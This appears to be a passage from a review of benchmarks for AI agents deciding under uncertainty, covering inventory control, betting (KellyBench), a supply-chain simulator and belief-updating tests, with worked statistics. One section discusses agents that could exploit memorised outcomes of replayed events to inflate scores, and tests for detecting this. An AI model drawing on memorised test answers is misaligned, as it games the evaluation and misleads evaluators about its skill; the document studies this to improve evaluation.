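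The planner's 89% in the third row could overstate how close it is to the best possible profit, because the reference there is not a certified upper bound. When demand doesn't depend on service, the reference solves for the best plan with all demand known, so no policy can beat it. When demand does depend on service, the reference starts from optimistic and pessimistic guesses about demand and searches for a plan consistent with the demand it would produce. The 89% is also not evidence that the planner handles customers' reactions ten points worse than it handles changing demand.

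Customers' reactions also make small shortages harmful. Barati and Hu calculate that goodwill tends to shrink unless the shop avoids shortages in at least 91.4% of periods, because goodwill falls much faster than it recovers. A policy that serves nearly every customer can still fall below that threshold if it often runs short by a few units.

An agent trained with SAC, a reinforcement-learning method, earned 60% of the reference without the demand model and 40% with it. An agent can always ignore extra information, so the 20-point loss was avoidable and must come from the informed version's training, which Barati and Hu describe as unstable. The only language model in the full comparison, a small one with 1.5 billion parameters, chose a few settings for a fixed ordering rule once per run and reached 60%.

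### Recorded prices and results

Outside inventory control, evaluators often replay real records. Operators of grid batteries buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, and they commonly report their revenue as a share of what they would have earned with perfect foresight of prices. The comparison is valid as long as the battery is too small to move prices. A large battery that sold in the most expensive hour would lower the price then, so using recorded prices would overstate the clairvoyant's revenue.

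The same share of the clairvoyant's revenue can reflect very different skill in different markets. Suppose a battery must fix its schedule the day before. It buys one unit at noon for 20 and sells it for 80 at seven in the evening, normally the most expensive hour. If prices are the same every day, this schedule earns 60 a day, which is 100% of the clairvoyant's revenue. Now suppose the price jumps to 1,000 on one day in ten, in one of the ten hours after noon, with each hour equally likely. The clairvoyant averages 152 a day. The same schedule is still the best one without foresight, but it averages 69, or 46%, so the operator's score falls by more than half with no loss of skill.

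Betting is a more extreme case. Suppose a bookmaker offers even money on whether a football match will have at least three goals, and the true probability is 0.55. A clairvoyant stakes everything and doubles its money on each match. A bettor who knows only the true probability does best in the long run by staking 10% of its money on each such match, which makes the money grow by about 0.5% a match. This optimal strategy achieves less than 1% of the clairvoyant's logarithmic growth.

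Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a formula that explains why. Let p* be the true probabilities, q the ones implied by the odds and p the bettor's own. If the odds include no profit margin for the bookmaker and the bettor stakes money in proportion to its beliefs, the logarithm of its money grows on average by

D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p).

D(p*‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from the truth and is zero only when the two are equal. The bettor therefore makes money only if its probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

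A clairvoyant's money grows by H(p*) + D(p*‖q), where H(p*) is the entropy of the result, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Subtracting the bettor's growth from this leaves a shortfall of

H(p*) + D(p*‖p).

The first term is the EVPI and the second is the forecasting error. For the match above, the EVPI is 0.688 and the clairvoyant's growth is 0.693, so a bettor without foresight can achieve almost none of that growth. A bettor that believes the probability is 0.65 picks the right side but stakes 30% of its bankroll each time, and it loses about 1.6% a match.

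The sum H(p*) + D(p*‖p) is also the bettor's average log loss, a standard forecast score equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Log loss therefore measures how far the bettor falls short of a clairvoyant. The market's log loss contains the same entropy term, H(p*), so subtracting the market's loss from the bettor's removes the part that nobody could have predicted and leaves a comparison between the bettor's forecasts and the market's.

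KellyBench uses this comparison. Agents start with £100,000 and bet throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They receive past results, player statistics and odds, and write their own forecasting programs. Grady and colleagues ran each of five models from early 2026 five times.

| Model | Average return | Log loss minus the market's | Lost everything in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
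| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +0.016 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +0.016 | No |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | +0.054 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +0.068 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | +0.080 | Yes |

All five agents forecast worse than the market on the matches they bet on, and Grady and colleagues consider this the main reason for the losses. The comparison is a little harsh, because agents bet where they disagree with the market most, which is where their mistakes are likely to be largest. The odds also included a margin of about 5.3%, so even an agent as accurate as the market would have lost money by betting heavily.

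Reporting forecasts separately from profits also exposed errors in placing bets. Nearly every model discussed the standard formula for sizing stakes, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent used no principled method to size its bets. In seven runs the agent wrote code for the formula but never called it. In one run, Kimi had a correct function for small stakes but accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

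Betting the minimum is a much simpler reference than the clairvoyant, and it shows that some of the losses were avoidable. The rules require one bet per matchday but allow a stake of a penny, so an agent could have kept practically all of its £100,000, a better result than any model's average. One GPT-5.4 run worked out that it had no advantage over the market and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season.

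Accuracy and profit can also rank forecasters differently. Suppose a contract that pays 1 if an event happens costs 0.60, and the true probability is 0.70. A forecaster that estimates 0.59 bets against the event and loses 0.10 on average. One that estimates 0.85 buys the contract and gains 0.10 on average, although its estimate is further from the true probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports accuracy, calibration and market returns separately in Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on real prediction markets. The benchmark gives every model the same news and market prices, so differences between models don't come from differences in search ability.

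Their accuracy measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 or 0. This too compares the agent with a clairvoyant, who would score 0. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of 0.70 still averages 0.21. Prophet Arena's market baseline, which treats the price as a forecast, is a fairer standard, though an agent could match it by repeating the price. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an agent's advantage over a well-calibrated market is only about 0.01 to 0.03 on this scale, so an evaluator needs many questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one.

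### Agents that remember the answers

When a benchmark replays real events, a language model trained on text written after them may have memorized the outcomes. It can then approach the clairvoyant bound without any skill, and comparing its score with the bound can't reveal this.

Suppose an agent runs the original shop on recorded days and remembers the demand on a quarter of them. On those days it averages 288, the same as the clairvoyant. On the others it orders 20 units and earns 120. Its overall average is 162, slightly above the same-information optimum of 160, which is what the best order without foresight would earn. The agent's score would look ordinary to an evaluator who compared it only with the clairvoyant's 288, and the agent would seem perfect to one who also knew the same-information optimum. On new days, however, it would earn a quarter less than it could.

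Grady and colleagues found direct evidence of such memories in KellyBench. Before a match between Burnley and Manchester City, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew the result, a 3–0 win for City, and that the result suggested a bet. It then added, "However, I must base my decisions on a reliable model", and followed its forecasting program instead.

The paper identifies three ways information about the future could reach an agent. The model may remember a result, remember something general about the season, or look results up online. The benchmark blocks internet access to prevent lookups. To keep agents from using memory, it relies on instructions to follow a rule-based strategy, under threat of being banned and losing all their money.

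In the runs that Grady and colleagues examined, the models complied. But the use of general knowledge about a season would be hard to spot. The 2023–24 season averaged 3.28 goals a match, compared with a historical 2.67, and had 82 draws instead of the usual 97 or so. Football forecasters often adjust their programs to predict more draws. An agent that remembered the high scores could leave out that adjustment, and the omission would look like an ordinary modelling choice.

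Grady and colleagues also argue that the models can't be making much use of their memories, since they all lost money. Their losses make large-scale cheating unlikely but don't rule out a smaller effect, because a model that lost 8% with some help from memory might have lost more without it. In seven of the 25 runs, results leaked into the data that the agent's own program used to make or test predictions. This worked against the agent, because such leakage can make a worthless strategy look profitable until real betting begins.

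Leakage is different from general knowledge that the agent could properly have had at the time. Baek and colleagues credit some of Gemini's success on H&M products to general knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear, which a shopkeeper would have before the season started. Memorising a particular swimsuit's sales from H&M's published data would be leakage. Either could raise a model's score on real products. The artificial products are a useful check because no model can have seen their sales in advance.

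An evaluator can also test for memory directly by running the same agent on records from before and after its training data ends, and comparing it with a fixed rule in both periods. The shop agent above would beat the best order by 2 a day on the older records and fall 40 short of it on the newer ones. The evaluator can also change the recorded results without changing what the agent sees beforehand. An agent that uses only its observations will place the same first bet either way, while one that relies on memory will start to lose.

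Live questions are a stronger remedy. Prophet Arena adds 20 events a day from open markets and records each forecast before anyone knows the answer. Its first evaluation covered 1,367 events that had settled by October 2025. But evaluators have to wait for results, and a model released later can't take the same test under the same conditions. Grady and colleagues plan a live version of KellyBench once models start to do well on the recorded season.

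Live testing also protects against information about the test problems leaking into an agent through its developers. Liu and colleagues chose the form of one part of SabreAgent after noticing a pattern in its errors on the test problems. They also told the language model that proposed ordering rules which type of problem had poor results. Vatsa and Eiers developed their demand forecasts while looking at results on all of InventoryBench. Both groups disclose this, and neither policy sees future demand when ordering. But their scores of 0.631 and 0.625 may be somewhat higher than the same methods would earn on new products, so the estimate that Gemini could have avoided at least 0.093 of its shortfall may also be too high.

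## Experiments with a reference that sees only what the agent sees

An evaluator who invents a task's world can make sure that no model has seen the answers. The evaluator also knows the world's true probabilities, so they can work out, as a reference, what a careful decision-maker should infer from the agent's own observations. Deb and Krishnan designed their supply-chain benchmark, STOCKTAKE, around this kind of reference to find out whether agents lose money because they misread the world or because they read it correctly and then act badly.

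### Twenty-six weeks of orders

The agent runs the import desk of an electronics company for 26 weeks and tries to minimize the total cost. It starts with 80 units, and customers usually want about 20 a week. Shipping a unit through the Suez Canal costs about $4 and takes three weeks. The route around the Cape costs $6 and takes four. Air freight costs $15 and takes one week, with a limit of 20 units a week. Every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20.

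Six hidden processes drive these costs: demand, the health of the main supplier, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the canal. Each moves at random between normal conditions and one or more kinds of disruption. The agent sees only symptoms, such as waiting times at the port, and some of them are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is always one grade too high. Canal traffic falls in the same way in the first week of a real closure as in a false alarm. Each week the agent must explain its reasoning in writing before placing an order.

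Nothing the agent does affects the hidden processes, so the uncertainty is exogenous. A random seed fixes all 26 weeks in advance, so different policies can face the same history. Deb and Krishnan run two policies of their own on each seed. One, the floor, ignores every symptom and orders enough to bring the total in stock and in transit up to about 93 units, always from the same supplier and by the same route.

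The same-information reference reads the same symptoms as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to keep an exact probability for every state of each hidden process. It then samples about 200 possible futures from those probabilities, tries a short list of actions against each one, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. Because the sampling is random, Deb and Krishnan average 20 runs of this policy on every seed.

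An agent's skill score is its saving over the floor as a fraction of the reference's saving:

skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) / (floor's cost − reference's cost).

On seed 1, the floor cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model saved $562 of a possible $2,169 relative to the floor, for a skill of 0.26.

### Similar diagnoses, different costs

In July 2026 Deb and Krishnan ran four language models on fifty seeds. A smaller model then read each week's written reasoning and listed the problems the agent said were happening.

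| Model | Disruptions named | Average delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds on which it beat the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

Each of the four models named 84% to 88% of the 283 disruptions, usually in the week they began. Yet their skill scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and the two models with negative scores were the quickest to name a disruption. The models also did well on different types of seed. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.86 on seeds where three or more disruptions piled up, but only 0.21 on seeds with short, separate ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on long port congestion, at 0.70, and worst on the pile-ups, at 0.33.

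Mean skill averages ratios, so it gives extra weight to seeds where the reference barely beats the floor. Deb and Krishnan leave out one seed where the floor beat the reference, and they flag three more where the difference between the two was under $700. DeepSeek ranks below Grok by mean skill but above it by median skill and by the number of seeds on which it beat the floor.

The comparison with the floor is the firmest result in the experiment. The floor's rule needs little more than the costs, delivery times and typical demand, which are all in the agent's instructions. Grok did worse than this rule on 29 of the 50 seeds. An agent that did worse than the floor on average could have avoided that shortfall without understanding the disruptions.

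### Empty shelves after a correct diagnosis

To look for agents that identify a disruption but don't act on it, Deb and Krishnan count how often an agent ran out of stock in weeks when it correctly named a current disruption. On the 15 seeds with long port congestion and rising demand, agents ran out in 34% to 43% of these weeks. The table gives the rates over all seeds, along with the rates for weeks when the agent named none of the current disruptions.

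| Model | Ran out after a correct diagnosis | Ran out without one | Disrupted weeks diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 19% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 14% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 11% | 69% |
| Grok 4.5 | 24% | 12% | 80% |

Every model ran out of stock more often when it had diagnosed the problem than when it had missed it. The diagnosis presumably didn't cause the shortages. Severe disruptions are both easier to notice and harder to withstand, so agents tend to get the diagnosis right in the worst weeks. Deb and Krishnan point out this confound themselves and add that an order placed weeks earlier may have caused the shortage.

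Even a very good policy would sometimes run out of stock, because customers want about 30 units a week during a seasonal rise and the agent can fly in only 20 when the port is blocked. It would be better to compare the agents' stockout rates with the reference's rate in the same weeks. If the reference also ran out in a third of them, the agents' rates would not be a sign of failure.

The stockout rate can't rank the models either, because an agent can keep its shelves full by overpaying. Grok had the lowest rate and Claude Sonnet 5 the highest, but Claude Sonnet 5 had a much better skill score than Grok.

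The models also failed to name any current disruption in 20% to 31% of the 677 disrupted weeks (last column of the table), which makes their diagnoses look less impressive than the 84% to 88% does. For the 84% to 88%, an agent gets credit for a disruption if it names that problem at any time after the start. False alarms don't count against it, so an agent that listed all six problems every week would score 100% with no delay. The speed of Grok and DeepSeek may therefore come partly from raising alarms more readily.

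### Doing too little and paying too much

Deb and Krishnan identify two opposite ways to fail after a correct diagnosis, based on the agents' written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 shows the first on seed 1, where the port was congested from week 17 to week 24. It detected the trouble in week 16 and skipped its next sea order. Later it ended four weeks in a row with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 per week. In week 22 it still ordered nothing by sea, citing 104 units already on their way, even though the congestion it had diagnosed was delaying them.

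The decision probably cost little, even though the reasoning behind it sounds foolish. A sea order placed in week 22 would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, when only two weeks remained. Customers would want about 60 units in those weeks, and 104 were already on the way. The agent must have lost most of the money elsewhere, perhaps through earlier orders or its use of air freight.

DeepSeek illustrates the second failure on seed 25, where the canal closed for two weeks. It flew in stock and ordered another 80 units by ship when it already had 117 in transit. Together, the 197 units would last about ten weeks at normal demand. The canal soon reopened, but the agent still had to pay for the stock, and it finished with a skill of −1.45.

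The evidence of bad decisions on the other seeds is less direct. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the floor on nine of the seeds with a skill score, and on each of those nine it spent more on air freight than the amount by which it trailed the floor. This doesn't prove that air freight caused the shortfall. Flying in a unit for $15 saves $5 if it prevents a missed sale, so an evaluator would have to subtract the cost of the missed sales that the flights prevented.

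GPT-5.4, in contrast, often left tools unused. On 87% of the seeds with a price spike, it never fixed its freight rate. Fixing the rate is free and only gives up the benefit of later price falls, so this was probably often a mistake. It also never paid for an inspection on 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems, but that may have been sensible. At worst, 6% of units are defective, or 1.2 in a delivery of 20. A $40 inspection recovers about 70% of these. Even if each recovered unit avoided $15 in repairs and a $20 missed sale, the inspection would save only about $29. An inspection would be worth its cost for a delivery of 80 units, so whether GPT-5.4 was wrong to skip it depends on how much it had ordered.

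### Is the problem acting or knowing?

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting, not at working out what is happening. This is plausible, and Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, also find that a model's actions don't reflect all the information it holds. But part of Deb and Krishnan's argument doesn't work. They reason that because the reference gets the same observations as the agent, any shortfall against it must come from acting on beliefs, not from forming them.

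A same-information reference removes the EVPI from the shortfall but not the forecasting error, such as that of the shop agent that misread its sales records. The skill score therefore can't show whether a model failed to recognize what was happening or failed to act on it. The argument that the models failed to act relies on their having named disruptions at similar rates.

Naming a problem is only a small part of what an agent needs to know, because the right order also depends on how likely the problem is and how long it will last. In STOCKTAKE, a congested port stays congested from one week to the next with probability 0.85, for up to eight weeks. If the congestion has just begun, the chance that the port is still blocked in three weeks, when a new sea shipment would arrive, is about 61%. An agent that thinks the congestion has an even chance of clearing each week would put that chance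 at 12.5%. This agent and one that knows the true probability would both write that the port is congested and get full credit for the diagnosis, but they would have good reason to place different orders.

DeepSeek's canal closure shows the same problem in a real run. In the first week, the model wrote "Disruption confirmed", although it had been told that a false alarm looks identical to a real closure for one week. In the simulator, closures and false alarms occur in a ratio of 5 to 2, so a sudden fall in traffic means a real closure about 71% of the time. The grading counts the diagnosis as correct, but if the model believed what it wrote, it was overconfident, and some of its spending on protection may have been due to forecasting error.

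Such errors can be large when evaluators ask for numbers. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) found that the probabilities small language models stated in card and dice games differed from the computed ones by 0.25 to 0.29.

The reference also uses the simulator's true parameters, such as the 0.85, while the agent gets only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan disclose this asymmetry, which no agent could overcome by reasoning better. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from not having the parameters, and an evaluator shouldn't blame the agent for that part. To measure it, one could give the agents the same tables or have the reference estimate the parameters.

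In other respects the reference is too weak. It considers only three order sizes: zero, four weeks of expected demand, and six weeks. When it simulates the future, it assumes that it will follow a simple stocking rule from the next week on. It also never buys the reports that reveal the true state of the canal ($30) or the supplier ($25), although agents may.

Agents beat the reference in 33 (17%) of the 196 runs that have a skill score. Luck could explain some of these, but with such a short list of actions, a better policy very probably exists. Deb and Krishnan call the reference Bayes-optimal in expectation in one place, but their description of it elsewhere as "a fair reference rather than an optimum" is the accurate one.

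The reference's knowledge of the parameters makes the agents' avoidable shortfall look too large, while its short list of actions makes the shortfall look too small. Nobody has measured either effect. Deb and Krishnan suggest adding a clairvoyant ceiling in future work. Such a ceiling would be well defined, because each seed fixes the whole history, and it would limit how far the reference could be from the optimum. Adding a penalty for foresight would tighten that limit.

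### How far to trust the scores

Each model ran only once on each seed, although language models can behave differently when they repeat a task. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran three models 30 times each through a 25-week stock-ordering game in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. The standard deviation of the total cost was between 26% and 52% of the mean. Four agents interact in that game and amplify each other's swings, so a single agent in STOCKTAKE may well vary less.

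Small differences in cost still have a large effect on the skill score. On seed 1, a 10% change in Claude Sonnet 5's cost would change its skill by 0.39. If a model's skill on any one seed varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of about 0.2 from this variation alone. GPT-5.4's lead of 0.13 over Claude Sonnet 5 could then easily be due to chance, but Claude Sonnet 5's lead of 0.62 over Grok would be hard to explain by chance.

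The fifty seeds are also not typical. Deb and Krishnan chose them from a pool of 200, discarding candidates on which the floor and the reference cost nearly the same and deliberately including many pile-ups. This is a sensible way to separate good decisions from bad ones. But it means the scores come from histories in which reading the symptoms usually helps, and an agent might compare differently with the floor on more typical histories.

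Choosing histories by their results can also make the reference look better than it is. In the original shop, ordering 60 units earns 40 a day more than ordering 20. If an evaluator kept only the days on which 60 did better, the difference would appear to be 240. The selection in STOCKTAKE is much milder, but it probably also inflates the reference's advantage.

A more direct test of knowing against acting would ask the agent for its probabilities and let a planner act on them.

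### A coding task with known probabilities

Vatsa and Eiers ran a test of this kind in October 2026, in a simulated world much smaller than STOCKTAKE. A coding agent works through a task in which some facts are hidden and every move takes minutes of work. The agent can be in any of 46 observable states. Because the probabilities are known, they can calculate the expected time of any policy exactly.

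A language model first read a one-page description of the task and estimated how likely each outcome of each move was. A standard algorithm then used these estimates to work out the best move in each observable state. Separately, a model chose the move in each state directly.

| Who decides | Minutes per task | Added to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| A controller that knows the hidden state | 18.82 | – |
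| A controller that tracks probabilities for the hidden state | about 27.9 | 9.1 |
| A table solved from the true probabilities | 29.94 | 2.0 |
| A table solved from the model's estimates | 29.94 | 0 |
| The model, after a quick judgement | 32.96 | 3.0 |

The model took 14.1 minutes longer than the controller with access to the hidden state. About 64% of this gap came from lacking that access, and no available move could have fully revealed the hidden state. Another 14% was the difference between a controller that also uses earlier evidence and a table that uses only the current observable state. The model also chose its moves state by state, so the table is the fair reference for it. Compared with the table, the model's avoidable shortfall was 3.0 minutes, or 21% of the gap.

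All of that avoidable shortfall came from the choice of moves, because the planner did no better with the true probabilities than with the model's estimates. Using the same planner for both makes this much better evidence of a policy error than STOCKTAKE provides.

The estimates may still have been wrong despite the zero, since a wrong belief does no harm unless it changes a decision. Vatsa and Eiers prove this for a final choice between actions and illustrate it with failed software tests. Under the losses they assume, once further reruns aren't worthwhile, an engineer should pass the failure to a colleague whenever the probability of a genuine fault is between 0.125 and 0.75. An engineer who estimates 0.3 when the true probability is 0.5 therefore still makes the right choice, but one who estimates 0.8 when it is 0.7 withdraws a code change that a colleague should have looked at first.

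When a model reasoned about what each move would reveal before choosing, the time fell to 32.21 minutes. The gap was then 13.4 minutes, of which 2.3 came from the choice of moves. However, the older Claude Opus 5 made these reasoned choices, while Claude Opus 5.5 made the estimates and the quick choices. Only the split for the quick choices therefore uses the same model throughout, and Claude Opus 5.5 might have taken less than 32.21 minutes if it had reasoned before choosing.

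With quick judgements, the models' choices matched those of the table solved from the true probabilities in only 54% of states, yet took just 10% more time. With reasoned judgements, they matched in 59% of states and took 8% more time. Many of the mismatches must have been in states that rarely came up or where two moves were nearly equally good. As with the sailor's routes, the number of matching actions would be a poor measure of the loss.

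In this world, a controller that treated the most likely hidden state as certain got stuck in loops and took 238.8 minutes, about 211 minutes longer than one that tracked the probabilities. The VSS measures this same kind of error. The language models' choices were far better than this controller's.

Like the shopkeeper with the fair's calendar, the controller knows the hidden state but not how its future moves will turn out, so the 18.82 minutes are not a full clairvoyant bound. Against a full clairvoyant, missing information could account for an even larger share of the gap, while the 3.0 minutes would stay the same.

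The experiment may also understate forecasting error, because Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, and a Claude model then estimated them. Models from the same family may share ideas about what is typical in coding work, which would make the estimates more accurate than they would be on real software projects. Vatsa and Eiers also designed the list of states to include the facts that the decisions depended on, so the model didn't have to work out which facts mattered.

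### A task where reading the evidence matters more

Another experiment that compares players with the exact optimum for the information they have suggests the opposite. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tests people and models on a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then says which button is different.

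A clairvoyant would always be right, but the best policy without foresight is right only 67.8% of the time. People and the best models were both right about 61% of the time, which is about 39 percentage points below the clairvoyant but only about 7 below the best policy without foresight.

To split these 7 points, Guiomar and colleagues keep the buttons that a player pressed and replace its final answer with the most probable one given the results. The improvement is the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion, and any remaining shortfall is the loss from pressing uninformative buttons. Across 36 combinations of model and setting, overall performance had a correlation of −0.99 with the first loss and −0.70 with the second. When eight models reasoned for longer, the loss from wrong conclusions fell by 10.9 points on average, and the loss from uninformative buttons fell by only 3.0.

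Much of the contrast with the coding world probably comes from the tasks. In the button game, a player who knows which button is most likely to be different only has to name it. In STOCKTAKE, an agent with perfect probabilities still has to weigh delivery times, storage costs and missed sales several weeks ahead, which leaves far more room for policy error. The models matter too, since *TERMS-Bench* found that within one negotiation task, some models lost most by failing to use the information they had and others by having too little of it.

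## Experiments that measure beliefs or supply missing information

To test whether an agent loses reward because it lacks information or because it doesn't use what it has, an evaluator can give it more information and see whether its results improve. What an improvement shows depends on the information supplied. Telling the shop agent which forecast its own sales records support corrects a forecasting error. If the agent is instead told that the fair is in town, which it could not have learned from the records, better results don't show that it had made a mistake.

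### True parameters for an inventory problem

*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) gave GPT-4o the true parameters of 70 randomly generated inventory problems, including the demand distribution, delivery time and costs, and asked it for an ordering rule. In a second condition, GPT-4o had to learn about each problem by talking to a language model that played a shop manager. A third system also learned by conversation but passed what it learned to conventional optimization software.

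The third system's rules cost 32.1% less on average than those of GPT-4o after a conversation, and 33.4% less than those of GPT-4o with the true parameters. Complete information therefore gave GPT-4o no measurable advantage (p = 0.66). This p-value is calculated as if the two averages came from unrelated problems. The 95% interval calculated the same way includes a benefit of about four percentage points from having the parameters. A problem-by-problem comparison would probably have been more precise.

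The parameters may also have added little. Demand in most of the problems followed a normal or Poisson distribution, and in conversation GPT-4o typically asked for the mean and standard deviation, which are enough to describe either distribution.

The comparison with the optimization software is stronger evidence. The software had no more information than GPT-4o had when given the parameters, yet it produced a cheaper rule in all 70 problems. GPT-4o could therefore have cut its costs by about a third without more information, which points to policy error. In one problem, GPT-4o's rule after a conversation was to reorder whenever stock fell to 89 units or below, which the shop could not follow because it had room for only 80. When given the parameters, GPT-4o produced a rule that stayed within the limit but was still costly.

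### Odds for a search problem

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. In the paper's simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent may guess immediately or check boxes one at a time first, and each check multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The experiment varied whether the prompt gave each box's probability of containing the prize, and whether the model reasoned in writing before acting.

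| Probabilities given | Written reasoning | Games that match the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | Yes | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |
| Reference policy | – | 100% | 0.649 |

Most of the rise from 23% to 94% probably reflects the agent's earlier lack of information rather than an error in its decisions. Without the probabilities, an agent can do no better than treat the three boxes alike, which earns about 0.50 on average if all the discount factors are equally common. The model's 0.476 was close to that, given the luck involved in 100 games. The reference policy uses the probabilities, so it is a privileged reference for the uninformed agent.

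The third row shows the policy error. The model had the probabilities but didn't reason, and it earned 0.436, less than an agent could earn without the probabilities. Written reasoning raised the reward to 0.625 without adding any facts.

The paper's description of the reference policy is also slightly wrong for three boxes. In that description, the agent guesses only if some box's probability exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise checks the most likely box. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.6. Guessing at once earns 0.5 on average, while checking the most likely box first earns 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48. If the code follows the description, a model can lose marks for guessing when that is the better move.

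The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks. When the model could look up a fact before answering a question, giving it an estimate of its own chance of being right raised its reward from 0.283 to 0.293. In another task, the model had to guess a data file's format from its name, and could run tests before running its code, but each test reduced its reward. Giving it estimated probabilities for the formats raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Among models trained on this task, the one given the probabilities earned 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the one trained without them. The model trained without them always ran a test first, even when testing reduced the reward much more than trying the code did.

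Several differences could explain why the facts seemed to help Qwen3-8B but not GPT-4o. Solving the box problem takes a few multiplications, while a good ordering rule has to allow for every demand that might arise before a delivery. GPT-4o also had to give a single rule to cover every situation, without a solver. Qwen3-8B had no other way to get the box probabilities, while GPT-4o could ask the manager for most of what it needed. Written reasoning may matter too, since Qwen3-8B earned no more with the probabilities than without them when its reasoning was switched off. Neither experiment gave both models the same task, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Duan and colleagues argue that bigger models alone won't close the gap with optimization software, but an experiment on one model from 2024 can't establish that.

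### Beliefs that move too far

An evaluator can also try to measure the beliefs an agent already has, instead of supplying them. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that chose laboratory experiments. The models worked on seven published datasets, with tasks such as finding the best combination of solvent, temperature and other conditions for a reaction. They proposed ten batches of experiments, one at a time, and saw the recorded results after each batch.

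After each batch, a smaller model read the agent's reasoning and proposals and estimated how likely the agent thought each option was to be in the best combination. On the six datasets that allowed it, Akke and colleagues then tested whether these beliefs changed as a rational agent's would.

A rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident already. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The test measures how the change in a belief depends on the belief's current level. For a rational agent, the slope is zero. A negative slope means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, which suggests overreaction. A positive slope means the agent clings to its earlier views.

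Suppose the shop agent reads a notice that should make it 80% sure the fair is in town, but it becomes 95% sure. When the day comes, its belief goes to 100% four times in five and to 0% otherwise, so it falls by 15 points on average. If an opposite notice takes the agent down to 5% when 20% would be right, its belief later rises by 15 points on average. As the agent's belief after the notice goes from 5% to 95%, the average later change goes from +15 to −15 points, which is a slope of −30/90, or −1/3.

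Errors in reading the beliefs can make a rational agent fail this test. Suppose half of a group of rational agents hold a belief of 0.3 and half hold 0.7, and no news arrives, so nobody's belief changes. The evaluator's readings are too high or too low by 0.1, at random. A reading that was too high will on average be followed by a lower one, and a reading that was too low by a higher one. The beliefs therefore appear to swing back. If σ² is the variance of the reading errors and v the variance of the true beliefs, the slope for a rational agent is

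−σ² / (v + σ²).

Here it is −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2, although nobody has overreacted.

Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the previous reading, bₜ₋₁, to stand in for the current one, bₜ. Their corrected slope is

Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁).

The error in the previous reading is unrelated to the errors in the two later ones, so it no longer creates a false slope. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

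After the correction, all five models still overreacted, even when the prompt replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones.

The correction removes only errors that are independent from one reading to the next. A reader that always exaggerates would report a rational 80% as 95% every time, making a rational agent look like the overreacting shop agent. Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the options in each batch and got similar results. But an agent that tries new solvents to learn about them may change its batch even when its beliefs stay the same, so beliefs inferred this way could also seem to move too much. The overreaction is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The test also doesn't measure how much the overreaction reduced the agent's reward.

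### Intending to explore

Exploration appeared in 92% of the models' written reasoning, yet the models proposed combinations close to ones they had already tested. When they had no outside tools, their stated intention to explore didn't correlate with two of three measures of actual exploration and correlated only weakly with the third. Akke and colleagues call this a competence gap, meaning that the models try to explore but can't find the parts of the search space where they would learn most.

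They support this with three changes to the set-up. Adding an instruction to consider every candidate and to reduce uncertainty did not change any measure of exploration. Giving the models a statistical tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty made them explore more. Removing the table of past results from the prompt but keeping the tool increased exploration further.

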